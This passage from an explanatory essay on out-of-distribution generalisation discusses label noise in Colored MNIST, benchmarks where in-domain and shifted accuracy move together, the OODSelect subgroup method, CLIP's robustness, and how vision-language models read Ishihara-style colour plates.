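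in-domain accuracy = 75 + 10s
out-of-domain accuracy = 75 − 65s

Each point gained in-domain lowers the test score by 6.5 points, which is why choosing networks by their in-domain score failed on this dataset in DomainBed.

Without label noise the result is different. If shape is always right, and colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test as before, the formulas become

in-domain accuracy = 100 − 15s
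out-of-domain accuracy = 100 − 90s

Now both scores rise as the network relies less on colour. The reversal therefore requires colour both to mislead the network and to raise the in-domain score above what shape can achieve, and label noise makes the second possible.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found this dependence on noise in real networks. They varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST and trained networks of many widths to zero error on the training images. Colour was tied to the label for 35% of the digits in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test. With little label noise, networks that did better in-domain also did better in the test, but with more noise, the networks that did better in-domain did worse in the test.

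In a similar experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used satellite images with five possible labels. They chose the training images so that the region of the world matched the label in 90% of cases, added label noise with a probability of 50%, and trained about 400 networks.

| Training labels | Region linked to label? | Network fits every training label? | In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
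| Clean | yes | yes | rise together |
| Noisy | yes | yes | move in opposite directions |
| Noisy | yes | no | rise together, but less closely |
| Noisy | no | not specified | almost unrelated |

The third row suggests that memorising wrong labels causes much of the damage. The networks in that row were trained on the same noisy data, but early stopping, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or a smaller size kept them from fitting all of it. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common, because a carefully labelled dataset would have a noise level far below 50%.

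The proposed explanation involves nuisance features, which have no bearing on the task. A digit's shape can't account for a flipped label, so a network that fits the label anyway must put some weight on other details of the image. Suppose it gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.02 each. On in-domain data, their contributions mostly cancel out. If a shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, the score drops by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, and every example that had scored between 0 and 1 gets the wrong label.

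In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of the labels wrong, a larger training set raised in-domain accuracy and lowered out-of-domain accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise. However, the simulated shift pushed each irrelevant feature against the trained classifier's weights. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift towards a right angle to those weights, the two accuracies began to rise together again. A shift unrelated to the classifier would usually be nearly at a right angle to its weights, as in the model with the two clouds. Memorised noise is thus most harmful when the shift targets the features used for memorising, as reversing the colours in Colored MNIST does.

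### Are benchmarks with a straight line the wrong test?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks on which accuracy after a shift rises with ordinary accuracy don't test for spurious features. The rising line on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that such features rarely matter in practice. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had the line.

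Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis. Suppose that a second hospital's images also show treated patients with tubes. The classifier would do well at both hospitals, and relying more on the tubes may raise both scores, even though the second hospital's images are an out-of-domain test. To expose the shortcut, the test would need to include patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

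The researchers recommend prioritising benchmarks where higher ordinary accuracy doesn't predict higher accuracy after a shift, and looking for events that break a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. This is good advice for comparing methods like IRM, because if using colour raises the test score, we can't tell from that score whether a method has stopped relying on colour. This problem may also help explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed and WILDS.

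But a benchmark can expose a shortcut even when accuracy in-domain and accuracy after the shift rise together. In the noise-free version of Colored MNIST, the accuracy of a network that always follows colour drops from 85% to 10% after the shift. The two scores in the formulas above still rise together, because relying on colour also lowers in-domain accuracy. A rising line is therefore better evidence about shortcuts that improve the ordinary score than about shortcuts in general.

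### What the average line hides

A benchmark can also contain both kinds of example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for large groups of examples on which the relation reverses. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data.
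2. Record which models label each out-of-domain example correctly.
3. Search for a group of a fixed size on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse.
4. Check the group on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1, for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | All out-of-domain examples | Selected group | Size of the group |
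|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 77% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera location | 0.89 | −0.77 | about 16% |

The search is designed to find negative correlations, so finding a few is not surprising. Two checks make the result more convincing. Randomly chosen groups kept the strong positive correlation, and groups of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The selected wildlife photographs tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals, while those left out tended to show centred animals in daylight, like the training data. In the X-rays, models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

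The size of the reversed group depends on the dataset. With a correlation threshold of −0.3, the group included about half of the test comments in CivilComments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

Accuracy on 77% of the X-rays can correlate negatively with ordinary scores even when the correlation for the whole set is strongly positive, because a correlation measures how consistently two scores move together but not how far. As an invented example, suppose that from the worst model to the best, accuracy falls by 1 point on 77% of the images and rises by 20 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.77 × (−1) + 0.23 × 20 = 3.8 points. The correlation of −0.60 is good evidence that better ordinary scores didn't help most of these patients, but it doesn't measure how much harm they did. To find that out, a hospital would need the change in accuracy for each group of patients.

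### CLIP and the hope that everything becomes familiar

Another approach is to train on data so varied that few inputs are unfamiliar. The best-known example is CLIP, which matches images with captions. It can classify images without training on the specific task, by comparing each image with a description of every possible label and choosing the best match. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models used this way were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than the usual linear trend would predict from their ordinary scores.

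CLIP did much worse on MNIST. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, reported that it labelled only 88% of the handwritten digits correctly. Logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest linear classifiers, did better. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation, and avoids it only if the training set is large and varied enough to make all data familiar.

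The comparison with logistic regression is a little unfair, because that classifier had trained on MNIST and CLIP had not. Ding and colleagues' small networks are a better comparison, because they were also tested on MNIST without training on it. They scored about 70% after training on photographs of house numbers. CLIP's 88% is good by comparison, so its broad training evidently carried over to some extent, but it is still far below the 99% that LeNet-5 reached after training on the same kind of image it was tested on.

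In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's success on other shifts comes from training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed such images until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are, and then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main explanation. The experiment is weaker evidence that CLIP learned a general rule, because removing the training images most like a given sketch can still leave many other sketches, from which a model can learn what sketches look like.

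CLIP's robustness also varies with the kind of change. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 51 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet networks on photographs that differ in some respect from the typical example of their class. They calculated effective robustness separately for ten such respects. The CLIP models had higher effective robustness on six, including unusual colour, texture and shape, but lower on unusual poses and partly visible objects. The two groups were about level on backgrounds.

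CLIP's robustness also depended on where its training data came from. Models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's collection, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Increasing the number of LAION images from 80 million to 400 million and then 2 billion raised accuracy but kept the models on the same trend, much as adding CIFAR-10 photographs moved a network along its line. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more for robustness than the quantity. If CLIP had learned one general rule for recognising objects, we would expect its strengths to depend less on the source of its data.

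### Numbers hidden in coloured dots

*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine newer image-text models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The 500 test images were modelled on the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which dots of one set of colours form a number among dots of other colours. They showed numbers from 0 to 99 in five colour combinations. Each image had a control version that kept the number's dots but removed the dots around them. The table shows how often each model named the number correctly.

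| Model | Background removed | With background |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 95.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 97.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 91.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 51.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 31.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.4 | 0.8 |

The score on the easier images poorly predicts the score on the harder ones. The four models above 95% in the first column range from 7.6% to 34.4% in the second, and the largest Qwen model did worse than the smallest. Twenty people with normal colour vision took a short version with ten pairs of images. They averaged 97% without the background and 89% with it, while GPT-4o scored 90% and 20% on the same pairs. With only ten images per condition, one answer changes a model's score by 10 points, but the gap is too large to be chance.

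Yes-or-no questions can make a model look much better than it is. When Ling and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an image contained a certain number, it answered yes 93.6% of the time if the number was there, but also 44.6% of the time if the number was wrong. Some other models almost always answered no.

These models date from 2024, and their successors may do much better, but *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found a similar weakness in somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, using distorted words instead of numbers. People read every example. The best model recognised about 20% of the English words, and models typically recognised fewer than 5% of the Chinese idioms exactly.

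The high scores without the background show that most of these models can read numerals made of coloured dots, which is harder than reading a plain recoloured digit. The models may have learned a general rule for numerals, or their training data may have contained many numerals in many colours. When Ling and colleagues switched the font from Arial to DejaVu Sans, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy without the background fell from 97.2% to 70.4%. This suggests uneven coverage in the training data, since a person who can read numbers in one of these plain fonts can read them in the other. The smallest Qwen model lost less than a point, so not every Qwen model has this problem.

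Some wrong answers seem to come from a shortcut. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods for Color Vision Deficiencies* (2025) reports that models shown Ishihara plates often gave one of a few numbers, such as 74, 42 or 3, and sometimes named a number when the plate contained none. All three appear on plates in the original test, which books and websites have reproduced for decades. The models may have learned to associate the look of a plate with its best-known answers. This shortcut would work on familiar plates but fail on new ones, just as relying on colour in Colored MNIST fails when the digits are recoloured.

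*ChromouVQA* (2025), another test with camouflaged images, found large gaps between models and people, and narrowed them by training models to match each camouflaged image with a clean silhouette of the hidden object. The improvement could come from a better rule or from wider coverage, since the training images were more like the test images. In the experiments with inverted digits, a network trained on inverted letters could read inverted digits it had never seen. Training a model on camouflaged letters and testing it on camouflaged numbers could help distinguish these explanations in the same way.
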